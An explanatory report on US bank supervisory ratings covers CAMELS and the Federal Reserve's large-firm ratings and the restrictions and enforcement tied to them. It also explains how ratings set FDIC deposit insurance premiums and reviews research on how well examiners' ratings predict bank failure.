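Supervisors normally start by issuing a finding called a matter requiring attention, or, at the Federal Reserve, a matter requiring *immediate* attention if the bank must give it priority. If the deficiency is significant enough, examiners may lower the rating or pursue enforcement, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, part of its June 2026 report on supervision. Large institutions had 457 of these findings outstanding at the end of 2025. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing all its outstanding safety and soundness findings, and it is closing or downgrading those that do not meet its new standards, so examiners may have fewer written findings to cite when they propose lowering a rating.

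At the next stage, a bank's directors might pass a resolution promising specific changes, or sign a memorandum of understanding with the supervisor. The supervisor does not publish these informal agreements and cannot ask a court to enforce them, but if the bank breaks its promises, the supervisor has a good reason to move to a formal order.

Formal powers come mainly from section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, under which an agency can order a bank to stop a practice and repair the damage, fine the bank or its staff, remove executives and, in extreme cases, end the bank's deposit insurance. Banks usually consent to an order instead of contesting it. The agencies generally publish final orders, so the public may learn that a bank must raise more capital without learning that its composite rating is a 4.

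A poor rating alone is not enough for an order. The agency needs legal grounds, such as a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the term "unsafe or unsound practice" in August 2026. Congress gave supervisors discretion to deem a bank to be engaging in such a practice if it receives a less than satisfactory score for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity and doesn't correct the deficiency. This provision doesn't cover capital, which has a separate regime.

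Restrictions can outlast the problems that led to them, because a supervisor must first confirm that the bank has fixed those problems. A rating system that rewards improvement therefore needs enough examiners to check for it. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* examined findings from reviews that covered the same issue at several large banks. It reported that for most of these findings, staff did not finish checking the bank's fixes until several months after the bank had submitted its evidence. The inspector general considered this too slow, although the guidance set no deadline.

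### Banks in troubled condition

A composite of 4 or 5 automatically puts a bank in "troubled condition", a separate legal category. Certain formal orders or a written designation from the bank's supervisor can also put it in that category.

A troubled bank must give its supervisor at least 30 days' notice before it adds a director or appoints a senior executive, and the supervisor can reject the candidate. The bank also needs permission for most "golden parachutes", which are special payments to departing executives. These limits are meant to stop the owners of a failing bank from installing a friend who will hide its losses, and to stop executives from leaving with money that depositors and the insurance fund will need.

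The limits can also make it harder for a bank in this position to hire new managers, which it often needs to do quickly. A capable candidate may not want to wait for approval to join a bank that might fail, especially if it can't promise much protection against losing the job.

### Borrowing from the Federal Reserve

Banks that run short of cash can borrow against collateral from their regional Reserve Bank through the discount window. The ordinary loan is primary credit, which is for banks in generally sound condition. Reserve Banks usually treat a bank as eligible if it has a composite rating of 1, 2 or 3 and at least adequate capital, unless newer information suggests that its condition has deteriorated.

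A bank that does not qualify for primary credit can ask for secondary credit. This normally costs half a percentage point more, lasts for a shorter time and comes with closer oversight. The Reserve Bank can refuse, because no bank has a right to a loan.

Congress added a firmer limit for the weakest banks. Under section 10B of the Federal Reserve Act, a bank with a composite rating of 5 generally can't have these loans outstanding for more than 60 days in any 120-day period, even if its capital ratios are still acceptable, unless a senior federal official certifies that the bank is viable. The limit is meant to stop the Federal Reserve from keeping a hopeless bank open while well-informed depositors withdraw their money, which would increase the insurance fund's losses.

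If a bank's main problem is liquidity, a downgrade to 4 can make emergency funding more expensive and less certain just when the bank is most likely to need it. The alternative is to lend on easy terms to a bank that supervisors think may fail.

### Prompt corrective action

In 1991, after supervisors had delayed action against failing savings institutions during the 1980s while the cost of closing them grew, Congress also created prompt corrective action, a system that depends much less on examiners' opinions. Section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act places each bank in one of five categories, mainly according to its capital ratios, and requires specific responses as those ratios fall.

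To be well capitalized, most banks need total capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets and must meet minimums for several other ratios. A bank below 8% is undercapitalized. It must limit its growth, normally stop paying dividends, and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets or less, it is critically undercapitalized, and its supervisor generally has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship or to document why another course would be better.

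These rules leave a supervisor little room to delay, and a bank can tell when it is nearing a threshold. But capital is a late indicator, because a bad loan reduces it only once the bank recognizes the loss. A bank can also run out of cash while its capital ratios still look healthy. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized shortly before it failed in 2023. Examiners can account for weak lending standards or an unreliable source of deposits in a rating before these problems affect the ratios, but supervisors must then be willing to act on a judgment.

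A supervisor can treat a bank as if it were one capital category lower if the bank has not corrected a poor score for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity. The supervisor must first give the bank notice and an opportunity to respond. The supervisor cannot use this power to move a bank into the critically undercapitalized category, so an examiner's judgment alone cannot trigger the 90-day deadline.

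A compute supervisor would have no obvious equivalent of the capital ratio. Counting detected break-ins, for example, would penalize operators that look for intruders. Automatic triggers might work for simpler facts, such as an overdue report or a lock that inspectors opened without a key.

### The separate rating for large firms

CAMELS covers banks, and the Federal Reserve rates their parent companies separately. Since 2018 it has had a Large Financial Institution (LFI) rating system for the largest parent companies, which covers most bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets and American holding companies of foreign banks with at least $50 billion.

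The LFI rating has three components: capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Examiners use four descriptions instead of numbers. A firm that *Broadly Meets Expectations* is strong enough to keep operating safely through a range of conditions. One that *Conditionally Meets Expectations* has material weaknesses that could endanger it if left unfixed in the normal course of business. *Deficient-1* means deficiencies put the firm's future soundness at significant risk, although they do not materially threaten its present condition. *Deficient-2* means deficiencies already threaten the firm's soundness or have made it unsafe.

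There is no composite rating. When the Federal Reserve decides whether a firm is well managed, it treats the three component ratings together as equivalent to a composite. In 2025 it asked whether to add a composite, and no commenter supported the idea.

Until January 2026, a firm with even one Deficient-1 could not be "well managed". The Federal Reserve had reasoned in 2018 that a firm was not in satisfactory condition unless it was sound in all three components. It revised the rule in November 2025, and a firm can now have one Deficient-1 and still be well managed if its other two components are in the top two grades. Two Deficient-1s or a single Deficient-2 still disqualify it. The Federal Reserve also dropped the presumption that it would take enforcement action over a Deficient-1, but kept the presumption of formal action for a Deficient-2.

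The main argument for the change was that too many apparently strong firms were failing the well-managed test. In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 firms were not well managed, yet their ratio of high-quality capital averaged about 3 percentage points higher than that of the firms that passed. The Federal Reserve took this as a sign that the rating did not match firms' financial strength. A critic replied that Congress requires a company to be both well capitalized and well managed because a firm with plenty of capital can still have poor managers. The critic is more convincing here, since a test of management that only tracked capital would add little. The Federal Reserve's better argument is its comparison with CAMELS, under which a bank can have a component rating of 3 and still get a composite of 2.

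The comparison does not hold if the bank's 3 is for management, because the statute also requires a satisfactory management rating "if such a rating is given". Several commenters argued that the governance and controls rating is effectively a management rating. The Federal Reserve answered that all three LFI components assess aspects of management, so none of them is *the* management rating. A large holding company can therefore be well managed with a deficient governance and controls rating, but a bank with a 3 for management cannot.

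Commenters also noted that the parent of Silicon Valley Bank would have passed the new test. The Federal Reserve did not dispute this, but said the bank's failure involved problems broader than the firm's "well managed" status, many of them outside the scope of the change.

The share of large firms that pass rose from less than 40% in 2024 to about 60% in 2025 and roughly 80% in the Federal Reserve's June 2026 report, according to Campbell (2026), *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. The rise to 60% came before the new definition of passing. Much of the later rise must be due to that definition, because the 2026 figures describe the position on 31 January, about two weeks after it took effect, and the standards for each component did not change.

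The practical effect is probably smaller than the headline figure, since a parent can pass its own test and still face restrictions because of a bank it owns. The Federal Reserve estimated that 10 of the 36 firms would have failed the new test in the third quarter of 2025 on their LFI ratings alone, but 14 once it counted the ratings of their banks and, for foreign firms, their other American operations.

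The Federal Reserve could make this change by itself. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) suggests that changes to CAMELS may last longer because they require cooperation among several federal and state agencies.

### Three ways a rating can change behavior

*Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?* (Bergin and Stiroh, 2021) distinguishes three channels through which the restrictions make a bank safer. Bergin and Stiroh both worked in the Federal Reserve System.

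A rating helps a bank's directors set priorities. An examination report may contain dozens of comments, and directors who see a 3 for liquidity know to read the liquidity comments first. Ratings would help in this way even if they had no legal consequences.

Restrictions can also reduce a danger directly. If a bank grows faster than its lending staff can manage, a limit on acquisitions slows that growth, whether or not the bank's managers agree with the supervisor.

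Finally, restrictions can give managers an incentive to fix problems. Suppose a group cannot buy a securities firm because its controls against money laundering are poor. If its managers want to make the purchase, they now have a reason to repair the controls, even if the purchase had nothing to do with money laundering. This only works if they value what they have lost, so the restriction may have little effect on a group with no plans to expand. A group also has less reason to make repairs if it doubts that supervisors will recognize them.

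The legal consequences are newer than the ratings. Bergin and Stiroh trace ratings back to at least 1926, when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sorted 900 banks into simple categories. The uniform system of 1979 was meant mainly to identify banks that needed special attention. The Federal Reserve did not list discussion with a firm's management among the main purposes until 2004, in a revised rating for holding companies. By then, Congress had made ratings a condition for entering new businesses. Bergin and Stiroh think this link makes official decisions more consistent and legitimate. It also makes the choice more consequential for an examiner who is hesitating between a 2 and a 3 and knows that a 3 will block a merger.

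### What happens to lending after a downgrade

If ratings change behavior, banks should act differently after a downgrade. Researchers have mostly studied lending, because it is easy to measure and because slower lending may harm businesses that did nothing wrong. The effect of a downgrade on lending is hard to isolate because banks get poor ratings when they are in trouble, and banks in trouble would lend less anyway.

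Kupiec and colleagues (2017), in *Does bank supervision impact bank loan growth?*, tried to isolate the effect of supervision by controlling for other influences on lending, including a bank's capital, liquidity and losses on existing loans. They found that loan growth was substantially lower at banks with poor ratings, and attributed the difference to supervision.

Kiser, Prager and Scott (2012), in *Supervisor Ratings and the Contraction of Bank Lending to Small Businesses*, reached a different conclusion about the cause. They compared changes in CAMELS ratings with changes in small business loans and small commercial property loans between 2007 and 2010 at banks with no more than $5 billion in assets. Both types of lending grew significantly more slowly at downgraded banks than at banks that kept healthy ratings, even after controlling for several balance sheet measures of health. Their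 evidence suggested that this was mainly due to poor financial health that did not fully show up in the balance sheet, rather than the downgrades or the supervisory process around them. A journal published a later version in 2016 as *Supervisory ratings and bank lending to small businesses during the financial crisis*.

Kiser and colleagues' finding is a problem for any study that relies on balance sheet controls. Examiners read loan files and question staff, so they may see trouble the accounts don't yet show. A researcher who has only the accounts can mistake the effects of that trouble for effects of the rating. In the May 2026 Federal Register notice, the FFIEC cited both studies when it argued that fewer downgrades over immaterial issues could increase the supply of credit. The notice's main text mentions the slower lending that Kiser and colleagues found but omits their explanation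 for it, which weakens the argument considerably.

The Federal Reserve's figures for large firms have the same weakness. Between 2020 and 2025, firms' assets grew by an average of about 3.5% in the year before they lost "well managed" status and about 1.1% in the year after. Firms that were well managed throughout averaged about 6.7% a year. The drop after the downgrade is large, but the downgraded firms were already growing only about half as fast as the others before it. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that underlying problems, or the work of fixing them, could explain some of the decline.

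A better test would compare similar borrowers who happened to face different supervision. *Bank Supervision and Corporate Credit Supply* comes closer to this by using the almost random assignment of federal examiners to large loans shared by several banks. After examiners downgraded a loan, banks reduced the credit they had committed to the borrower. Public companies could replace the money from financial markets, but smaller private companies used up cash, cut investment, and had slower sales growth. This is stronger evidence that examiners' judgments affect lending. But the examiners graded individual loans, so the results do not measure how a lower CAMELS rating affects a whole bank.

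Lending can also rise after supervision becomes stricter. *The Death of a Regulator* examines savings institutions that were moved to stricter agencies when the government abolished their supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Their small business lending rose by roughly 10% on average. The increase was concentrated in well-capitalized institutions and was especially large at those that changed how they were managed. Stricter supervision forces a weak bank to conserve capital, but a healthy bank may respond by correcting poor practices and then be able to lend more.

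## How ratings enter the price of deposit insurance

A poor rating restricts what a bank may do and can also make its deposit insurance more expensive. The FDIC calculates the price from a published formula, so anyone can estimate what a downgrade costs. A downgrade in a single component costs a healthy small bank surprisingly little.

### The assessment base and the range of prices

The price of deposit insurance is the assessment rate, which the FDIC sets in basis points (hundredths of a percent) per year. The FDIC multiplies this rate by the bank's assessment base, which is the bank's average total assets minus its average tangible equity, a measure of its best-quality capital. A bank with $1.11 billion of assets and $111 million of tangible equity has a base of about $1 billion, so each basis point costs it about $100,000 a year. The base includes nearly everything the bank owes, including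 debts that the FDIC doesn't insure. The FDIC bills quarterly in arrears and collects payment for January to March on June 30.

The price varies with risk because insured depositors have little reason to care how their bank invests. If every bank paid the same rate, a bank could make riskier loans, keep the profits if the loans were repaid, and leave much of the loss to the insurance fund if they weren't. All banks paid the same rate until 1993. Even after that, Congress barred the FDIC for about ten years from charging most healthy banks anything while the fund was large enough, so only a few banks paid a price that reflected their risk.

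For established small banks, the composite rating sets a minimum and a maximum deposit insurance rate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines a small bank as one with less than $10 billion in assets, and an established bank as one that has been insured for at least five years.

| Composite rating | Minimum rate (basis points) | Maximum rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 | 18 |
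| 3 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 or 5 | 18 | 32 |

This schedule applies as long as the fund holds less than 2% of the deposits it insures. In June 2026 it held 1.43%, according to Traders Union's *FDIC outlines bank resolution overhaul and assessment cuts*. Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, gives the same overall range of 5 to 32 basis points for established community banks in mid-2026. A bank with long-term unsecured debt can get a discount of up to 5 basis points or half its initial rate, whichever is less. New small banks start from flat rates of 9, 14, 21 or 32 basis points, depending on their risk category.

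### The formula for small banks

Within those limits, the FDIC calculates the rate from seven financial ratios and a weighted average of the component ratings. Capital adequacy and management each count for 25% of the average, asset quality for 20%, and earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk for 10% each. An unofficial copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, last checked on 4 August 2026, has the same weights. Examiners, by contrast, must not average the components to reach the composite rating.

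The FDIC multiplies each measure by a fixed number and adds the results to a uniform amount of 9.352. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical bank rated 2 on every component.

| Measure | Multiplier | Imaginary bank | Effect on rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform amount | | | 9.352 |
| Leverage ratio (capital as a share of assets) | −1.264 | 10% | −12.640 |
| Pretax income as a share of assets | −0.720 | 1.2% | −0.864 |
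| Nonperforming loans as a share of gross assets | 0.942 | 0.6% | 0.565 |
| Foreclosed and similar property as a share of gross assets | 0.533 | 0.1% | 0.053 |
| Brokered deposits above 10% of assets | 0.264 | 0% | 0 |
| Yearly asset growth above 10% | 0.061 | 0% | 0 |
| Loan mix index | 0.081 | 70 | 5.670 |
| Weighted average component rating | 1.519 | 2.00 | 3.038 |
| Total | | | 5.17 |

Brokered deposits, which a bank obtains through middlemen, tend to leave quickly when another bank pays more. The loan mix index multiplies each loan type's percentage of the bank's assets by a loss rate for that type. The loss rate is about 4.5% for construction loans and 0.7% for home mortgages, so a bank pays more for insurance when it makes construction loans, even if all its borrowers are paying on time.

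The ratings have a fairly small direct effect on the price. If every component went from 1 to 5, the weighted average would add only about 6 basis points to a bank's rate. Downgrading management from 2 to 3 adds 0.38 basis points. The imaginary bank could offset that by raising its leverage ratio by 0.3 percentage points, while moving about 1.2% of its assets from home mortgages into construction loans would raise its rate by roughly as much as the downgrade. The limits set by the composite rating often matter more than the multiplier.

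### The statistics behind the multipliers

Until 2016, the FDIC priced insurance for the safest group of small banks with a model that predicted rating downgrades. The model estimated the chance that a bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 would fall to 3 or worse within a year, as a proxy for the chance of failure (FDIC, 2016). A bank's price therefore depended partly on a forecast of the rating examiners would give it.

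The current formula, which the FDIC proposed in *Assessments* in 2015, is based on the estimated probability that a bank will fail within three years. The proposal also abolished the old risk categories for established small banks, so that the same formula covered all of them. Predicting failure is closer to what an insurer needs to know, but banks seldom fail outside a crisis, so the data for the model comes mainly from a few bad periods.

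The American Bankers Association objected that the formula counted capital twice, through the leverage ratio and through the capital adequacy rating. It argued for a much lower weight on the leverage ratio at well-capitalized banks, which by its count were 99.9% of all banks. The two measures do overlap, but the leverage ratio has the larger effect. One extra percentage point of capital saves a bank 1.26 basis points, while an upgrade in capital adequacy from 2 to 1 saves only 0.38. Counting both can be reasonable because examiners consider things the ratio doesn't measure, such as whether the owners could put in more money.

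### A downgrade at a small bank

Suppose examiners cut the imaginary bank's management rating from 2 to 3, which raises its weighted average from 2.00 to 2.25. If they leave the composite at 2, the bank pays the rate the formula gives. If they also cut the composite to 3, the formula gives the same rate, but the bank must pay the 8-point minimum.

| Ratings | Rate (basis points) | Yearly bill | Increase |
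|---|---|---|---|
| Management 2, composite 2 | 5.17 | $517,000 | |
| Management 3, composite 2 | 5.55 | $555,000 | $38,000 |
| Management 3, composite 3 | 8.00 | $800,000 | $283,000 |

The bank earns about $13 million a year before tax, so the smaller increase costs it roughly 0.3% of its profit and the larger one about 2%.

The increase from a composite downgrade depends on the bank's starting rate. If its ratios already produced a rate of 10 points, the 8-point minimum would make no difference, and the bank would normally pay only the extra $38,000. The minimum therefore affects banks whose accounts look good but whose examiners are worried. This is sensible if the examiners have found something the accounts don't show, though it is expensive for the bank if they are wrong. A composite of 3 can also raise the bank's brokered deposit figure, because a bank can subtract certain reciprocal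 deposits only if it is well capitalized and has a composite of 1 or 2.

A blocked merger could easily cost the bank more than the increase in its insurance bill. Suppose the bank expected to save $2 million a year by buying a neighbor and closing duplicate branches. A one-year delay would cost it about 50 times as much as the smaller increase and about seven times as much as the larger one. The $2 million is invented, but a one-year delay to any merger worth more than $283,000 a year would cost more than either increase. The management downgrade alone can also end the parent company's "well managed" status, so a bank with a small increase in its bill may still face a serious obstacle to a merger.

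A new rating affects the price from the day the bank's regulator notifies it in writing, even in the middle of a quarter. If another agency supervises the bank and the FDIC disagrees with that agency's rating, the FDIC can use its own instead. A bank can ask the FDIC to review its risk assignment, but it can't use that process to challenge the CAMELS rating. It must keep paying during the review. If the assignment changes in the bank's favor, the FDIC credits the overpayment with interest.

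### The scorecard for large banks

Banks with at least $10 billion in assets get their rate from a scorecard instead. The FDIC gives each bank a performance score, in which the weighted average CAMELS rating counts for 30%, the ability to withstand losses on assets for 50% and the ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20%. It then multiplies the performance score by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, based on a loss severity score that estimates how much the fund would lose if the bank failed. The largest and most complex banks have a separate scorecard.

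The FDIC weights the CAMELS components the same way it does for small banks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Subpart A of Part 327* gives the conversion as S = 25 + (20/3) × (C² − 1), where C is the weighted average rating and S is the score. An average of 1 gives 25, an average of 2 gives 45, and anything from 3.5 upward gives 100. Because C is squared, the score rises faster as the rating worsens from 1 to 3.5.

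A large bank with a 2 for every component, a total score of 45 and a neutral loss multiplier would pay a rate of about 7.5 basis points, which the FDIC calculates from the total score with a cubic formula. Downgrading the bank's management rating to 3 would raise its CAMELS score from 45 to 52 and its total score by about 2 points. Its rate would rise by about 0.5 basis points, or $5.2 million a year on an assessment base of $100 billion.

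The FDIC can also raise or lower a large bank's total score by as much as 15 points for risks the scorecard misses. Raising this bank's score from 45 to 60 would bring its rate to about 12.3 basis points, an increase roughly nine times as large as the one from the management downgrade. The composite rating doesn't limit the rates of large banks, which all have the same range of 5 to 32 basis points.

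### Whether the price changes what banks do

A bank deciding whether to make riskier loans will compare the extra insurance cost with the extra income. If the imaginary small bank moves $50 million from home mortgages into construction loans that pay 2 percentage points more, it earns another $1 million a year in interest. The change in its loan mix raises its insurance bill by about $138,000. The increase equals roughly 14% of the extra income, which might sway a close decision but would not stop a bank that was confident about construction.

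A bank at the bottom of the range may pay nothing extra for getting slightly worse. If the imaginary bank had a leverage ratio of 11%, the formula would give 3.9 points before the management downgrade and 4.3 after it, so the bank would pay the 5-point minimum both times. This is probably common. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting small banks' rates by 2 basis points, which Summers estimates would reduce established community banks' yearly bill from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion. Those rounded figures imply an average rate of only about 6 points, so many banks must be at or near the minimum.

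The maximum premium weakens the riskiest banks' incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a bank has a one-in-five chance of failing this year, and its failure would cost the fund 15% of its assessment base. The expected loss is 3% of the base, or 300 basis points, but the bank pays at most 32. Healthier banks cover the rest. Risk-based premiums make the sharing of losses somewhat fairer, but they are too small to deter much risk-taking by themselves. For a bank that wants to expand, restrictions on mergers are a stronger deterrent.

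### Setting a price from a secret rating

The FDIC both insures deposits and helps supervise banks, so it can use a confidential supervisory rating to set a bank's premium. It puts the rating into its pricing formula and invoices the bank privately. This way, the rating affects what the bank pays without being disclosed to borrowers or depositors.

The price has to stay confidential as well. The formula is public, and most of its ratios come from accounts that banks publish. An outsider who knew the imaginary bank's exact rate after the downgrade could subtract everything else and work out that its component ratings had a weighted average of 2.25. If the bank had only 2s before, its rating for either capital or management must have worsened. The regulations therefore keep confidential the part of the risk assignment that reflects supervisors' evaluations and forbid banks to advertise their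 assignments.

This arrangement gives up one possible benefit of risk-based pricing. Large depositors with uninsured money could use a published premium as a warning. Their reaction might discipline a bank more than the premium itself does, but it could also set off a run.

### Charging banks more when they are weak

Banks pay the highest rates when they can least afford them. Suppose that after a few terrible years, the imaginary bank is losing 1.5% of its assets annually and its leverage ratio has fallen to 6%. Nonperforming loans make up 5% of its assets and foreclosed property 1%, and its loan mix index has risen to 90. Examiners give it a composite rating of 4, with 3s for liquidity and market risk and 4s for everything else. On the same $1 billion base, its rate would be about 21 basis points and its bill $2.1 million, four times what it paid when it was healthy.

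The $1.6 million increase is about a tenth of the bank's yearly loss. That is unwelcome but unlikely to decide whether the bank survives, and the 32-point maximum limits further increases. The case for charging it anyway is that a discount for weak banks would make healthy competitors pay even more of the cost of failures, and would reward a bank for reaching the condition the premium is meant to discourage.

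The problem is larger when many banks weaken together and their failures drain the fund. In December 2009 the FDIC made banks prepay their premiums through the end of 2012, although it could exempt any bank that the payment would endanger. The FDIC can also impose an emergency charge of up to 10 basis points if the fund falls close to zero. A bigger fund makes such measures less likely, and the FDIC's target is 2% of insured deposits.

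That target bears on the changes the FDIC proposed on 25 June 2026. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) would cut rates by 2 basis points for small banks and by 1 for large ones, and large banks could get a further discount for being ready for an orderly closure. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new rates as closer to what a stable fund needs. The fund has passed its legal minimum of 1.35% but is well short of 2%, so the cuts would save banks money now but leave the fund with less for the next crisis than current rates would.

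The proposal would also raise the asset threshold for large banks from $10 billion to $30 billion, which S&P Global says would move 76 banks to the small-bank formula. Their composite ratings would then directly limit their rates, and the FDIC would lose its 15-point adjustment for them unless it created a replacement. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026). The FDIC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the existing rates and scorecard still apply.

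## What ratings predict and how much they depend on the examiner

The FDIC charges some banks more when examiners lower their ratings, and a rating of 3 can stop a bank's parent from expanding. Both practices assume that examiners learn something the bank's published accounts don't reveal, and that a different examiner would have given about the same score. The FFIEC defended the first assumption in its May 2026 Federal Register notice, citing research as evidence that ratings contain information not readily available from balance sheets or other public material. The research supports this, but mainly for recent ratings and imminent failures. The second assumption has less support.

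### Ratings and accounts as predictors of failure

The largest recent test is *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations. It covers about 10,000 commercial banks from 2000 to 2023, of which about 550 failed. The composite rating was good (1 or 2) in 89% of quarterly observations and poor (4 or 5) in only 3%. Among banks within a year of failure, 70% had a 5 and 17% had a 4. Only 7% still had a 1 or 2, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it collapsed.

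Supervisors therefore usually know when a bank is close to failing. But anyone who reads the bank's accounts might know it too, so Correia and colleagues compared the ratings with a simple statistical model that used a bank's income, its reliance on fixed-term deposits and its recent loan growth. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a bank that is about to fail as riskier than one that isn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. The scores below come from forecasts that used only data available at the time.

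| When the bank failed | Ratings alone | Public accounts alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Ratings predict bank failure slightly better than accounts do for the coming year, and clearly worse after that. Loan growth explains much of the difference. Banks that had expanded their lending fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, but their ratings were only slightly worse than those of other banks. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may overlook the dangers of a boom, as investors do. Supervisors may also hesitate to restrain a bank that is growing and still profitable, because a mistake would do economic and political damage.

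At one year, combining ratings with accounts adds little on the measure in the table but much more on a stricter one. If a supervisor wants a short list of the banks in most danger, the threshold can be set so high that the list catches only a tenth of the coming failures. About 28% of the banks on that list would fail within the year if it were drawn from ratings alone, about 30% if it were drawn from accounts alone, and about 50% if it were drawn from both. This is the study's best evidence that examiners know things the accounts don't contain.

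When failures are rare, even accurate ratings produce mostly false alarms. About 29 in 10,000 banks failed within a year of a typical observation. If supervisors set the threshold to catch nearly 90% of failures, they also flag about 5% of the banks that survive. Out of 10,000 banks, they would catch about 26 that fail and flag roughly 500 that survive.

Older studies also found that ratings contain private information. Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez review several of them in the New York Fed's *Economic Policy Review* (1999). Berger and Davies (1994) found that a bank's shares tended to underperform after a downgrade, even though the rating was secret. Berger, Davies and Flannery (1998) found that supervisory ratings of bank holding companies and market data, such as bond downgrades, each helped to forecast the other. Barker and Holdsworth (1993) controlled for a wide range of public information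 and found that ratings still predicted failure.

Gaul and Jones (2021), in an OCC working paper covering 1984 to 2020, found that the composite and management ratings were significant predictors of a bank's later performance and risk. The period includes the bank failures of the 1980s and the 2008 crisis, so the relationship does not depend on one unusual decade. However, at the longer horizons in the table, ratings predict less well than the accounts do.

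### When supervisors influence the outcome

Rimmy Tomy, of the University of Chicago, thinks predicting failure one year ahead is an easy test. The Altman Z-score, an old formula that uses a few accounting ratios, predicts corporate bankruptcy a year ahead with 95% accuracy (Tomy, 2026). A rating of 5 could also predict failure very well but be of little use if supervisors give it only once outsiders can see that the bank will fail, which they might do partly to protect their own reputations.

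The forecast is also partly circular. Supervisors usually decide when a bank closes, so some of the accuracy of a 5 comes from supervisors predicting their own decision. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed from 2000 onward, 529 failed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers to close banks. Their composite ratings before failure averaged 4.9. The 28 that failed on other days, when supervisors were less likely to have chosen the date, averaged 4.4.

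Successful supervision distorts the test in the opposite direction. Suppose ten banks are rated 5 and eight of them would fail if nobody intervened. Supervisors persuade five of the eight to raise new capital in time. Three banks fail, and a researcher counts seven false alarms, although only two of the ratings were wrong. Correia and colleagues found that about 30% of banks rated 5 failed within three years. The other 70% must include both banks that supervisors helped to save and banks that were never in such danger, and a researcher can't separate the two groups using failure records alone.

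The public accounts are not independent of the examiners either, because banks often correct their reports just after an examination. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its equity downward and a 2% chance of revising it upward. The ratio of equity to assets at failing banks typically fell by about 9 percentage points over five years, and about 4 of those points appeared only after revisions. When accounts outperform ratings, it is partly because examiners corrected the figures.

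Correia and colleagues tested how much these corrections matter by running the accounts model without the revisions. Its one-year score was 0.929, compared with 0.933 with them, so the corrections add little to the forecast. The threat of an examination may matter more, because a bank that expects someone to check its loan files has a reason to report honestly from the start. No study of regularly examined banks can show what the accounts would look like without that threat.

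### How quickly ratings go stale

Examiners rate a bank on a particular date, but supervisors rely on the rating until the next examination. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, written before the system had an S, Cole and Gunther (1995) measured how much accuracy ratings lose as they age. They took the latest rating of each of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 and checked which of them failed between April 1988 and March 1990; 244 did.

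For comparison, they built a statistical model from seven accounting measures, including equity, overdue loans, income and large certificates of deposit. They fitted it to earlier failures, so that it used only information a supervisor could have had at the time. They then marked the worst 10% of banks under each method as likely to fail and counted how many of the banks that actually failed were in that group.

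| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the accounts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| July to December 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| April to December 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| All of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All dates | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings predicted bank failures as well as the model only when they were no more than two quarters old. Among banks that examiners had not rated since 1986, ratings missed about 40% of the failures, while the model missed 5%.

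Age may not be the only reason. In the 1980s, supervisors waited longest between examinations of small banks and banks they believed were sound, so a bank that failed with a very old rating was often one they had misjudged from the start. Because a composite has only five values, Cole and Gunther also broke ties by averaging the component scores. They acknowledge that examiners never meant the components for this purpose, but they got similar results with other weights.

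In an analysis for the New York Fed, Hirtle and Lopez used ratings from full examinations between 1989 and 1995 to study how long an old rating adds information to a bank's latest accounts. They found that the private information in a rating became useless after 6 to 12 quarters and lost its value faster in years when the industry was in trouble. The San Francisco Fed's *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* gives a separate range of about 3 to 6 quarters for banks with poor ratings.

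These findings are compatible with Cole and Gunther's two-quarter figure, because a year-old rating can be a worse guide than the latest accounts and still improve a forecast that uses both. Hirtle and Lopez considered annual examinations reasonable, since their range marks when the private information in a rating has lost all its value, and a supervisor would want to re-examine the bank before then. The 18-month cycle for healthy smaller banks is six quarters, the bottom of that range.

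However, staleness does not explain why ratings predict poorly over several years. Correia and colleagues found similar gaps between ratings and accounts when they restricted their data to examination dates. Apparently even a fresh rating mostly describes a bank's present condition.

### Federal and state examiners at the same bank

Some state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examinations on a set schedule, so a researcher can compare the two agencies' scores for the same bank without worrying that the stricter agency chose the weaker banks. Using this comparison, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that federal examiners were systematically tougher. Tomy suggests that state examiners may care more about credit and jobs in their own state, while federal examiners may worry more about the stability of the national system. The comparison shows that the two groups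 apply the same scale differently, but it doesn't show which group is right.

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study what happens to banks that get the stricter examiners. They looked at banks whose last four examinations before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 had alternated between state and federal examiners. If the latest had been a state examination, the bank was likely to face a federal one in the next 18 months, as the crisis was spreading. These banks resembled banks due for a state examination next in other respects, such as size, capital and earlier ratings.

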